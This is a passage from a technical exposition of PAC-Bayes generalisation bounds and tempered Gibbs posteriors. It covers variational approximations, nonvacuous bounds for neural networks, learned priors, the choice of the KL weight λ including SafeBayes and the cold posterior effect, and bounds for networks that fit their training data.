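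In the two-coin example, ln Z was −5.561 after eight heads in ten tosses, and the Bayesian posterior gave the 0.8 coin a weight of 0.873. If the family contains only distributions with all their weight on one coin, the best ELBO is −5.697. The gap of 0.136 between ln Z and this ELBO is ln(1/0.873), the KL divergence of the one-coin distribution from the true posterior.

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained networks this way in 1993, minimising squared error plus a KL divergence for networks with four hidden units and a few hundred examples. They justified this sum using data compression, as the length of a message that encodes both the weights and the remaining errors. Blundell and colleagues applied the idea to larger networks in 2015 with a method called Bayes by Backprop. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues write the Bayes by Backprop objective as r(ρ) + ηKL(ρ‖π)/n in *Tighter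 Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). Here λ is n/η, so η = 1 gives the ELBO.

### When the approximation keeps the rate

A valid bound on the approximation does not show that it learns as fast as the exact Gibbs posterior. To settle this, Alquier and colleagues prove that the approximation satisfies the same high-probability oracle inequality as the exact Gibbs posterior, except that the minimum is over F instead of all distributions. The difference between the two limits is

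(2/λ) × min over ρ in F of KL(ρ‖π_{λ/2}),

where π_{λ/2} is proportional to π(θ)e^{−λR(θ)/2}, a Gibbs distribution built on the true risk. The approximation keeps the rate if this difference shrinks at least as fast as the excess risk in the exact posterior's own limit. They prove a similar result for the faster rates available under Bernstein's condition.

Gaussians often meet this condition. The earlier calculation for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n also applies if the Gaussian is centred on the best predictor and the risk changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change. The spread increases the risk by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, while the KL divergence grows only as (d/2) ln n. With λ proportional to √n, the excess risk shrinks as (ln n)/√n, the same rate as for the exact posterior.

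For log loss, *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations* (2017) studies posteriors formed by raising the likelihood to a power α, which corresponds to λ = αn. Proofs that an exact posterior concentrates near the truth implicitly compare it with the prior restricted to good parameters. A Gaussian family does not contain this restricted prior, so the theorem for variational approximations needs an explicit condition on the family.

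These results apply to a fixed model as n grows. For a network with 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images, (d/2) ln n is about 2.6 million, so the limit is vacuous. A useful guarantee for such a network has to come from the KL divergence of the posterior that training finds.

### The Gaussian KL divergence and weight decay

When each weight has its own posterior mean m and standard deviation s, the earlier formula for the KL divergence between Gaussians becomes a sum over the weights of

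(m − a)²/(2σ²) + ½[s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)],

where a and σ are the prior's mean and standard deviation. Halving a weight's standard deviation without moving its mean costs 0.318. Doing this to all 471,000 weights would cost about 150,000, nearly three times the number of training images.

The first term is the source of weight decay, a common training method that adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. If every a is zero and the standard deviations stay fixed, only the means can change, and the objective r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ becomes

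r(ρ) + ‖m‖²/(2λσ²) + a constant.

With λ = 60,000 and σ = 0.1, the coefficient of ‖m‖² is 0.0008. A narrower prior or a smaller λ strengthens the decay. If the prior is centred on the network's random starting weights, the same term pulls the weights towards those values.

However, ordinary weight decay trains a single network, and a posterior concentrated on a single network has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. A finite bound requires adding noise to the weights, and the other terms in the formula determine how much. If the empirical risk rises as ½h times the squared change in a weight, where h is the curvature, the best posterior variance is s² = 1/(λh + 1/σ²), and the weight's width adds ½ ln(1 + λhσ²) to the objective λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π). For a weight with no effect on the loss, the width stays at its prior value and this added term is zero. With the values above, the term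 is 3.2 for a weight with h = 1. The objective therefore favours "flat minima", regions where many weights can vary without raising the loss. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber linked such regions to good performance on new data in 1997.

### A training run

The method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, "PAC-Bayes with Backprop", repeats a short cycle:

1. Fix the prior's means and standard deviation, and start the posterior at the prior.
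2. Draw a standard normal number v for each weight, and set the weight to m + sv.
3. Run a batch of 250 images through the resulting network, and combine the mean loss with the KL divergence from the formula.
4. Compute the gradient. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight, the loss contributes g to the derivative for m and gv to the derivative for s.
5. Adjust every m and s slightly to reduce the objective, then return to step 2 with new random numbers.

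The cycle works because the distribution of v does not depend on m or s. The gradient for the sampled network, averaged over draws of v, therefore equals the gradient of the posterior's average loss.

The 0-1 loss doesn't work in step 3 because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes the number of mistakes, so the gradient is almost always zero. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train with log loss instead. To keep it bounded, they replace any probability below 0.00001 with that value, then divide the loss by its new maximum of 11.5.

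Certification is a separate calculation that uses the 0-1 loss. Because r(ρ) is an average over infinitely many networks, it is estimated by drawing 150,000 networks from the posterior and averaging their error on the sample. The binary KL inequality then gives an upper limit on r(ρ), which is less than 0.1 percentage points above the estimate when the error is about 1%. Using this limit, the Langford–Seeger form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on R(ρ). The first limit fails with probability at most 0.01 and the PAC-Bayes bound with probability at most 0.025, so the certificate holds with probability at least 96.5%.

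García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, use implicit differentiation to compute the gradient of the Langford–Seeger limit, which has no simple formula. This lets them put the certificate itself into the training objective. They also give a method for optimising bounds on the 0-1 loss.

### The first useful bounds for large networks

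In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. They added noise to each weight in turn to see how much the network could tolerate. This method does not work for large networks, because a single weight often has almost no effect. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy instead optimised the means and standard deviations of all the weights together, and Alquier calls their result a milestone.

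They trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They first trained an ordinary network, then used its trained weights as the starting means of the posterior. They centred the prior on that network's random initial weights. A union bound over a grid of values let them choose the prior's variance after seeing the data.

The network with one hidden layer of 600 units had 471,000 weights and biases. Its randomised version misclassified 2.8% of the training images and at most 3.4% of new ones, and the bound on its error rate was 16.1%. Across six architectures, the largest with 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. Bounds based on the capacity of the whole class of networks are vacuous at this size, since they need at least as many examples as parameters.

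The smallest of these bounds, 16.1%, had a KL divergence of 5,144, or 0.011 per parameter, so the typical weight had barely moved from its prior. The divergence still accounts for nearly all of the gap between the bound and the training error of 2.8%. With the same training error and a divergence of zero, the bound would be about 3.4%. A test on held-out images gave an upper limit of about 3% on the error.

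Their training objective was also close to the ELBO. It contained the square root of the KL divergence, which at the objective's minimum is equivalent to a fixed weight λ = 2√(2nK), where K is the KL divergence plus the small confidence terms. Here λ ≈ 47,700. Their loss was the log loss divided by ln 2, for which Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = n ln 2, or about 38,100.

Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels. It fitted 99.3% of them, but its randomised version had a KL divergence of 201,131 and a vacuous bound. The bound thus distinguishes a network that has learned something from one of the same size that has memorised its labels.

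### Priors learned from part of the data

Much of the KL divergence in these bounds measures the distance from random weights to trained ones. Most of this part can be removed by training the prior on the first n₀ examples and evaluating the bound on the other n − n₀. The prior is independent of the second group, so the proof for a prior fixed in advance still applies. The posterior can be trained on all n examples, because the bound holds for every posterior. The drawback is that n − n₀ replaces n in the bound, and the empirical risk is computed only on the second group. Ambroladze and colleagues proposed such priors in 2006.

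Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues show how much it helps to train the prior on part of the data. For a convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits, a prior centred on random weights gave a test error of 5.1% and a bound of 21.7%. Training the prior on half the images reduced the error to 1.0% and the bound to 1.55%. The KL divergence per example fell from 0.10 to 0.0001.

A prior can also be trained on all the data if the training is differentially private, meaning that no single example influences the prior much. Dziugaite and Roy tried this in 2018, correcting the bound for the reused data. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy's tightest bound on MNIST was 21%, for a predictor with 12% test error. For a predictor with 6% error, the bound was 65%. The training algorithm was proven private only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

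Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained convolutional networks with up to 15 layers on CIFAR-10. Their best bound was 16.7%, using 70% of the images for the prior, and the test error was 14.75%. Training the same network using Bayes by Backprop, with η = 0.1, gave a lower error of 14.1% but a bound of 55.7%.

The certificates also helped to choose training settings. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. Choosing among many settings requires another union bound, but with 30,000 examples this would have little effect on the certificate, even for 42 million combinations.

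### Later results

A Gaussian posterior is useful only if the network tolerates noise in its weights. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images, still had 84% accuracy using the noisy network's last hidden layer, so the final layer's readout was more fragile than the hidden features.

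Their own guarantee avoids noise and KL penalties on the weights, so it is not a PAC-Bayes bound. They divide the training images into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. The guarantee is the sum of upper limits on three rates:

- the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the missing part
- its disagreement with the network trained without that part
- the disagreement between that network and the one trained on everything, measured on unlabelled images

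The first two limits help with diagnosis. Someone who wanted only a guarantee could replace them with the extra network's own error on the missing part, which would usually give a lower total.

Göring and colleagues also report a bound by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), who certify a separately trained substitute and measure how often the real network disagrees with it. The table gives only a rough comparison of these results because the guarantees cover different objects.

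| Work | Data | Approach | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Prior centred on random weights | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, ten classes | Prior centred on random weights | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, ten classes | Prior trained on half the data | 1.0% | 1.55% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Prior trained on 70% of the data | 14.75% | 16.7% |
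| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Certified substitute | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Held-out parts and disagreement | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Held-out parts and disagreement | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The network with the lowest bound for CIFAR-10 is now much more accurate than the one that had it in 2020, but the gap between error and bound has grown from 2 points to 8.

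### What the best attainable bound depends on

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, when a bound depends on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and a divergence such as KL, the best attainable bound depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over values of the empirical risk. The proof idea is to group the predictors by their number of mistakes on the sample and redistribute any posterior's weight within each group in proportion to the prior. This leaves the average empirical risk unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence, because the posterior and prior now differ only in how much weight each group gets. The bound can therefore be minimised by a posterior that keeps the prior's relative weights among predictors with the same empirical risk. For the basic bound, the result also follows from the formula for the minimum, which the Gibbs posterior attains.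 The minimum depends on −ln Z_λ, and Z_λ is the prior average of e^{−λr(θ)}, which depends only on the distribution of r under the prior.

The number of weights thus has no direct effect on the best attainable bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had noticed that the KL divergence was generally lower in deeper networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks' learned priors already had lower risk, so there was less to gain by moving the posterior away from them.

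The theorem also means that if a bound is low for real labels and vacuous for random ones, the prior must give more weight to low empirical risk when the labels are real. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how much weight the basic bound requires. If poor predictors contribute almost nothing to Z_λ, the bound can reach a target G only if the prior weight of the good ones is at least e^{−λG + λ²/(8n)}/δ. The requirement is mildest at λ = 4nG, where it becomes

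e^{−2nG²}/δ.

For a limit of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, the minimum prior weight on the correct labelling is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. They compare this with the weights given by some simple priors for MNIST. A prior that sorts the images perfectly into ten classes but assigns the class names at random gives the correct labelling a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is large enough. One that sorts the images into 20 pure clusters and labels each at random gives it about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small.

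These thresholds are much stricter than necessary because the basic bound is loose when errors are rare. Under the Langford–Seeger form, a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on predictors with no training errors is enough for the same 1.5% limit, and the prior with 20 clusters would get a limit of about 0.1%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds require less prior weight. The theorem still applies to the Langford–Seeger form. It does not apply exactly to Gaussian posteriors, which cannot sort predictors by empirical risk alone and are also affected by the shape of the loss around a solution.

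### Learned priors against a held-out test

The examples that a learned prior has not seen could also serve as an ordinary test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two uses in 14 published experiments. From the reported test error of the network at the prior's centre, they calculated the test-set bound it would get on the examples kept for the PAC-Bayes bound. This test-set bound was lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate in 13 cases. It was 1.2% compared with 1.55% for the convolutional network on MNIST, and 15.6% compared with 16.7% for the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 calculation assumed 18,000 remaining images when there were 15,000, but correcting this raises the test-set bound only to about 15.7%.

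The advantage of PAC-Bayes here is that the posterior can learn from all the examples, but in these experiments this reduced the error only slightly. The final CIFAR-10 predictor had a test error of 14.75%, compared with 14.90% for the network at the prior's centre. A narrow prior keeps the bound tight but lets the posterior move very little from that centre. For someone who only needs a certificate, a bound from a held-out test set is simpler and usually tighter.

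### Does PAC-Bayes explain why networks generalise?

These results weaken the claim that PAC-Bayes explains why trained networks do well on new data. When the prior is learned, most of what needs explaining happens during the prior's training. The bound confirms that the network at the prior's centre predicts well, but doesn't explain why.

The case that these bounds explain generalisation is stronger when the prior does not use the data. Dziugaite and Roy found that networks trained on real labels lie in broad regions of low error fairly close to their starting weights, while the network trained on random labels had a KL divergence about 40 times as large. This is a real difference between learning and memorising, but they leave open why ordinary training finds such broad regions.

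Another candidate is the architecture itself. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that deep networks have a natural prior that favours good predictors. They cite results for infinitely wide networks with random weights, whose outputs stop depending usefully on the input as the depth grows without limit. But practical networks have finite depth, and experiments by Valle-Pérez and Louis, whose bounds tracked actual errors, suggest that random weights do favour functions that suit real data. The bound shows how such a preference leads to low error.

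Priors can also favour networks that compress well. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used such a prior in 2022 and obtained a bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 without training the prior on the data, according to Göring and colleagues. Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute this result more to the idea of compressibility than to PAC-Bayes.

Göring and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features a network learns. They added a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. The networks still fitted nearly all their training images, but their accuracy on new images fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that grouping images by class helps networks generalise, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the networks.

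## How heavily to weight the KL penalty

In the basic bound, λ appears in two of the terms added to the empirical risk:

[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n).

For a given posterior, the sum is smallest at λ = √(8n[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]), where the two terms are equal. If the KL divergence stays fixed as n grows, the best λ grows like √n and the penalty shrinks like 1/√n. Under log loss, Bayes' rule uses λ = n, and the second term is then 1/8 at every sample size.

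The table shows the whole penalty, in percentage points, for a posterior with all its weight on spam filter A. The KL divergence is 0.693 and δ is 0.05.

| Sample size n | λ = √n | Best λ | λ = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 12.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 12.5 |

Germain and colleagues noted this drawback of λ = n and also tried λ = √n. Their larger constant, 1/2, comes from applying Hoeffding's lemma as if R(θ) − ℓ, the risk minus the loss on one example, could range from −1 to 1. For a fixed predictor, R(θ) is a fixed number, so the difference varies over an interval of width 1 and the lemma gives 1/8.

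A λ of order √n works well when the KL divergence is small. The best λ exceeds n once KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) exceeds n/8, but the penalty is then at least 25 percentage points. Dziugaite and Roy's network came close to that point, with a λ of about 0.87n.

### When λ can grow in proportion to n

The constant 1/8 in the bound comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for the most variable losses possible, so the posterior may predict much better than the bound guarantees. Bernstein's condition, which gave the faster rates for the Gibbs posterior, limits this variability for predictors that are nearly as good as the best one, θ*.

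If D is the loss of θ minus the loss of θ* on the same example, the average of D² is at most K times the excess risk, E(θ). For losses between 0 and 1 and λ ≤ n, the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² with x = −λD/n bounds the exponential average in the proof. The term λ/(8n) then becomes (λK/n)E(ρ), so with probability at least 1 − δ,

E(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ*) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + (λK/n)E(ρ).

At λ = n/(2K), the last term is half of the left side. Subtracting it and doubling gives

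E(ρ) ≤ 2[r(ρ) − r(θ*)] + 4K[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

The penalty now shrinks like 1/n, apart from any growth in the KL divergence, even though λ is proportional to n.

The right fraction of n depends on the label noise. Suppose θ* is the true rule, but each label is wrong with probability q. If θ disagrees with θ* on a fraction m of inputs, the average of D² is m and the excess risk is m(1 − 2q), so K is 1/(1 − 2q). Then λ = n/(2K) is 0.4n when 10% of labels are wrong and 0.05n when 45% are wrong. If λ reaches n/K, the last term is as large as the left side and the argument gives no bound. Even with perfect labels, where K = 1, this happens at λ = n.

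### Tuning λ on the data

The best λ for the basic bound depends on the KL divergence, which depends on the data, but the user has to fix λ before seeing the data. A union bound solves this problem, as it did for a choice among models. The user lists N values of λ in advance, replaces δ with δ/N, and then picks the value that gives the tightest bound.

The list can be short. If λ is too large or too small by a factor of c, the penalty is (c + 1/c)/2 times its minimum. If the list consists of powers of two, some value is within a factor of √2 of the best possible λ, and the penalty is at most 6% above its minimum. Ten values, from 1 to 512, are enough for the 1,000 e-mails. They add ln 10, or 2.3, to the confidence term. The best of them, 256, limits filter A's future error rate to 10.5%, compared with 9.3% for the user who happened to fix λ = 200 in advance. For a million examples, 20 values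 are enough, which add only 3.0.

This procedure finds the λ with the best guarantee, which may be quite different from the λ with the best predictions. Most of the research on λ concerns finding the latter.

### A regression in which Bayes' rule overfits

When a coin with a heads-probability of either 0.5 or 0.8 gave eight heads in ten tosses, the Bayesian posterior weight on 0.8 was 0.87. With λ = n/2 it is 0.72, and with λ = 2n it is 0.98, as if there had been sixteen heads in twenty tosses. Bayes' rule gives the appropriate degree of confidence if one of the two values is correct and the prior is right, but it may not if neither value is correct.

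Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a fair coin and two candidate models, which put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. The candidates are equally wrong, but in 100 tosses there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more, and the Bayesian posterior then favours one candidate by at least a million to one.

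Their main experiment, which they analyse further in the 2017 version, uses ordinary linear regression with 50 input variables, of which only the first four affect the outcome. A fair coin toss decides whether each data point is ordinary or "easy". Ordinary points have noise of variance 1/20, while easy points have all inputs and the outcome exactly zero. The candidate models use between 0 and 50 inputs and assume the same noise variance everywhere. This assumption is false, but the set of models contains the true regression line, and the easy points lie exactly on it. The best model has four inputs and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two types of point.

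Under Bayes' rule, the posterior moved to larger and larger models as data arrived, and its squared-error risk was about three times that of the best model until the sample reached 100 points. It also underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but much more slowly with 100 inputs than with 50. When the noise really was constant, Bayes' rule performed excellently with either number of inputs.

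Grünwald and van Ommen call the cause hypercompression. The Bayesian forecast averages over many models. Unlike any single model in the set, this average can be confident near zero and vague elsewhere, which gives it a very low log loss even though the individual models predict poorly. After about 90 data points, the cumulative log loss of the averaged forecasts was more than 30 below that of the best single model. If the model and prior were right, the probability of a gap this large would be less than e⁻³⁰.

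#### Why a smaller λ helps

Let θ* be the model with the lowest expected log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the trouble disappears if, for every θ, the ratio

[p(y | x, θ)/p(y | x, θ*)]^{λ/n}

has an average of at most 1 under the true distribution. The Gibbs posterior is then the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model, one that does contain the truth, so the standard convergence results apply.

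With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the largest λ that meets this condition is n if the true heads-probability is 0.8, in which case the model is correct. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.8 coin is still the better candidate, but the largest λ is only 0.29n. Below the critical value, the posterior converges at a rate of (ln n)/λ, so choosing λ too small by a constant factor slows learning by about the same factor.

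The critical value depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, estimates a good λ by trying 25 values of λ/n between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the examples so far, and records the expected log loss that a predictor drawn at random from that posterior would have on the next example. It then chooses the λ with the smallest total loss.

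Scoring the averaged forecast instead would mean choosing λ by the marginal likelihood, as Bayesians choose other settings. This fails because hypercompression makes values of λ near n look good. Grünwald and van Ommen also found that cross-validation failed with log loss but worked with squared error.

SafeBayes consistently chose λ below n in the misspecified regressions. In a version with polynomial inputs and 100 points, it chose about 0.4n. It needed roughly twice as much data as with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information. With a correct model, it was only slightly worse than Bayes' rule.

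In one ridge regression, SafeBayes did better than Bayes' rule even though the model was correct. The prior was too wide, with a much larger variance than the true coefficients had.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their misspecified example "evilly chosen", and they do not prove that Bayes' rule would fail forever with infinitely many inputs. But the effect persists, at a smaller scale, when the easy points are slightly noisy. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite work by de Heide that found substantial gains from SafeBayes on several real data sets, though they acknowledge in the *Supplementary material* that SafeBayes does not fix every kind of misspecification.

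#### Other ways to choose λ

Some statisticians care more about accurate uncertainty estimates than about prediction error. In 2019, Syring and Martin proposed choosing λ so that 95% credible intervals, the ranges that hold 95% of the posterior weight, contain the target 95% of the time over resampled data sets. In *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026), their procedure takes up to 50 trial values with 500 posterior fits each, or 25,000 fits for one data set. The paper's own method takes less computation because it estimates the variances from posterior draws. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) uses a criterion that avoids the normalising constant Z_λ.

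These methods are designed for different goals, so they can give different values of λ. A λ chosen in one of these ways has no PAC-Bayes guarantee unless the user chooses it from a list fixed in advance and applies a union bound over the list, which loosens the guarantee.

### Neural networks that predict better with λ above n

Research on Bayesian neural networks has found the opposite problem. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported the first systematic evidence that such networks often predict better at temperatures below 1, which they called the cold posterior effect. The temperature T is n/λ, so a posterior is cold when λ is above n. They also applied the temperature to the prior, which multiplies the variance of a normal prior by T.

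They sampled from the posteriors of two networks. For a residual network on the CIFAR-10 images, both accuracy and log loss improved markedly once λ exceeded 10n. Even at λ = 10,000n, the averaged predictions were better than both those at λ = n and those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the best λ was between about 5n and 100n.

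Many researchers had already used cold posteriors, sometimes without intending to. Wenzel and colleagues list variational methods that multiply the KL term by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and one sampling paper in which a programming mistake set the temperature to 1/√n. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at λ = n.

Poor sampling could have caused the effect, so they tested their sampler on synthetic data. They drew networks from the prior and used them to generate the labels, so both the model and the prior were correct. The best temperature was then 1, and a slower, more accurate sampler gave similar results. This suggests that the effect on real data comes from some mismatch between the data and the Bayesian model, though a sampler that works on small synthetic problems could still fail on a large network.

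#### The PAC-Bayes account

*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (Pitas and Arbel, 2022) argues that there was never a strong reason to expect λ = n to be best. The ELBO corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound at λ = n, but with limited data another value may give a smaller upper bound on the test loss.

They derive a formula for a network approximated as linear in its weights near a trained solution. The posterior is a normal distribution centred on that solution, with the same variance for every weight. As with the Gaussian posteriors described earlier, this variance shrinks as λ or the curvature of the loss grows. A narrower posterior has a lower average training loss, but the term that bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk grows with λ and becomes infinite at a finite value of λ.

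On three regression data sets and MNIST, a related bound rose and fell with the test log loss as λ changed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Pitas and Arbel rescaled both curves before comparing them, so the comparison covers their shape but not their level. They also acknowledge that the bounds contain quantities unknown in practice, and that they did not control the error in their estimates. Using a single variance for every weight is also a crude approximation. If it makes the approximate posterior too wide in the directions that matter, narrowing it will help whether or not the exact posterior needs cooling.

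#### Rival explanations

**Data augmentation** means training on shifted or mirrored copies of images. The copies carry some information that the sample size n does not count, which could justify a larger λ. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) repeated the two experiments of Wenzel and colleagues with much more careful sampling. At λ = n, the Bayesian network did better than both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks. When the researchers reran the original code without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared.

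That result is strong for these two networks, but it does not settle the matter. Pitas and Arbel report that the effect remained when Nabarro and colleagues built a likelihood that properly accounts for augmentation. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and persists without augmentation in some models.

**Data curation** may also contribute. People who build image collections tend to keep the pictures that are easy to label, so the labels are less noisy than the likelihood assumes. Aitchison proposed this explanation and found that it accounts for only part of the effect.

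The prior is a third possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Normal priors on the weights are convenient, but nobody knows whether the functions they make likely resemble real ones. Better priors have weakened the effect in small networks but strengthened it in large ones. Noci and colleagues showed that augmentation, curation and a bad prior can each produce the effect.

**Approximate inference** can also produce it, as *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows. In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the best uncorrelated approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. If a prediction depends on the difference between the weights, its exact variance is 0.20, but the approximation gives 0.38. A temperature of 0.53 corrects this. If the prediction depends on the sum, the exact variance is 3.8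 and the approximation still gives 0.38, so the right temperature is 10. The posterior is usually narrow in the directions that the data constrain, so predictions for familiar inputs tend to need a temperature below 1, while those for unfamiliar inputs may need one above 1.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Yijie Zhang, 2024) gives a condition that all these explanations have to meet. A wrong likelihood or prior causes a cold posterior effect only if the Bayesian posterior underfits. Part of the reason is that raising λ never increases the average training loss of a Gibbs posterior. If raising λ above n also improves predictions on new data, the Bayesian posterior fit both the training data and the new data less well than it could have.

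### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The regression studies recommend λ below n, and the neural network studies recommend λ above n. These findings are compatible, because λ can correct for a likelihood that gives the data either too much or too little weight.

In regression with normal noise, using the weight λ has the same effect on the coefficients as multiplying the assumed noise variance by n/λ. If a model assumes a noise variance of s² and the true variance is v, the appropriate λ is therefore ns²/v. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the best model has a noise variance of 1/40, but the points that carry information about the coefficients have a noise variance of 1/20. This suggests λ = n/2, not far from the 0.4n that SafeBayes chose in the polynomial version. The calculation is rough because it ignores that a large model fits some of the noise, which lowers its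 estimate of the noise variance.

Curated labels lead to the opposite error. Suppose the likelihood assumes that 10% of labels are wrong when only 1% are. Each mistake should then divide a predictor's relative weight by 99, but the likelihood divides it by only 9. Since 9 to the power 2.1 is about 99, the correct posterior has λ of about 2.1n. Yijie Zhang shows more generally that changing the temperature amounts to using Bayes' rule with a different likelihood and prior.

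The best λ also depends on the width of the prior. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) analyses a generative model whose best temperature can be calculated exactly, and finds that it moves from warm (λ below n) to cold as the prior becomes stronger. The same pattern appeared in a Bayesian generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces artificial data and the other is trained to detect them. Across four prior widths, cold posteriors did best under narrow priors and warm ones under wide priors. This is consistent with the ridge regression in which the prior was too wide and SafeBayes improved on Bayes' rule by using a smaller λ. It is less clear that prior width explains Wenzel and colleagues' results, since the priors of image classifiers differ from real functions in other ways too.

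Some of the contrast comes from the methods. SafeBayes searches only values up to n, so it could not have found a cold posterior effect. The two groups also measure success differently. Grünwald and van Ommen look mainly at squared error, and they consider Bayes' rule adequate for someone who cares only about the log loss of the averaged forecast. Wenzel and colleagues measure accuracy and that log loss, and find Bayes' rule inadequate for both.

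How much λ matters also depends on the amount of data. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering does not affect predictive performance. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with very little data. On simplified Atari games, lower temperatures were clearly associated with higher scores.

### Guarantees when the training error is near zero

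A cold posterior may predict well, but the basic bound cannot guarantee it, because the term λ/(8n) alone reaches 100% at λ = 8n. Other bounds for Gibbs posteriors have the same weakness. They grow like λ/n or its square root and take the same value for real and random labels, so for large networks they are vacuous once λ exceeds n.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, derive a bound that stays informative. Their paper, first released in October 2025, concerns networks large enough to fit even random labels almost perfectly. They start from a form of the PAC-Bayes bound without λ, and calculate the KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the training errors at every smaller weight γ:

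KL(ρ_λ‖π) = ∫₀^λ [r(ρ_γ) − r(ρ_λ)] dγ.

This follows from the fact that the derivative of −ln Z_λ is r(ρ_λ). On a graph of training error against γ, the divergence is the area between the curve and its final height. If a network drawn from the posterior has no training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk is at most

2[A + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

where A is the whole area under the curve up to λ.

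With real labels, the training error falls quickly while γ is still small, so the area under the error curve is small, whereas with random labels the error stays high until γ is large. Two networks can therefore have the same training error at the final λ and very different bounds. The training errors at high temperature already indicate good performance at low temperature.

The area A can stay bounded as λ grows. If the prior gives a total weight p to predictors that make no mistakes on the sample, Z_λ is at least p, so A is at most ln(1/p) for every λ. With 8,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and p = e⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit on the error rate is 2.7%. Cooling the posterior then preserves the guarantee, but the theorem does not show that cooling improves predictions.

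Maurer and colleagues tested the idea on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units and n = 8,000 training images. The tasks were to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They raised λ in steps from 0 to 64,000, or 8n. With real labels on the digits, the training error fell from 50% to 17% at λ = 500 and to 10% at λ = 1,000. With random labels, it reached about 10% or less only at the largest λ, where the bound was correctly above 50%. For real labels, the bound was close to the test error on the digits and somewhat looser on CIFAR-10.

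These figures are not certificates, because the training method, Langevin dynamics, adds noise to gradient descent and only approximates the Gibbs posterior. A rigorous correction would need step sizes of around 10⁻⁷, far too small to use. Maurer and colleagues instead multiply the measured area by the smallest factor that makes the bound for random labels at least 50%, the known error rate, and apply the same factor to the real labels. The factors were 0.77 for the digits and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, so the correction lowered the bounds. The correction assumes that the approximation distorts the areas for real and random labels in the same proportion. The corrected bounds held in every case Maurer and colleagues tried, but they can justify the assumption only for a simplified linear model at very low temperature.

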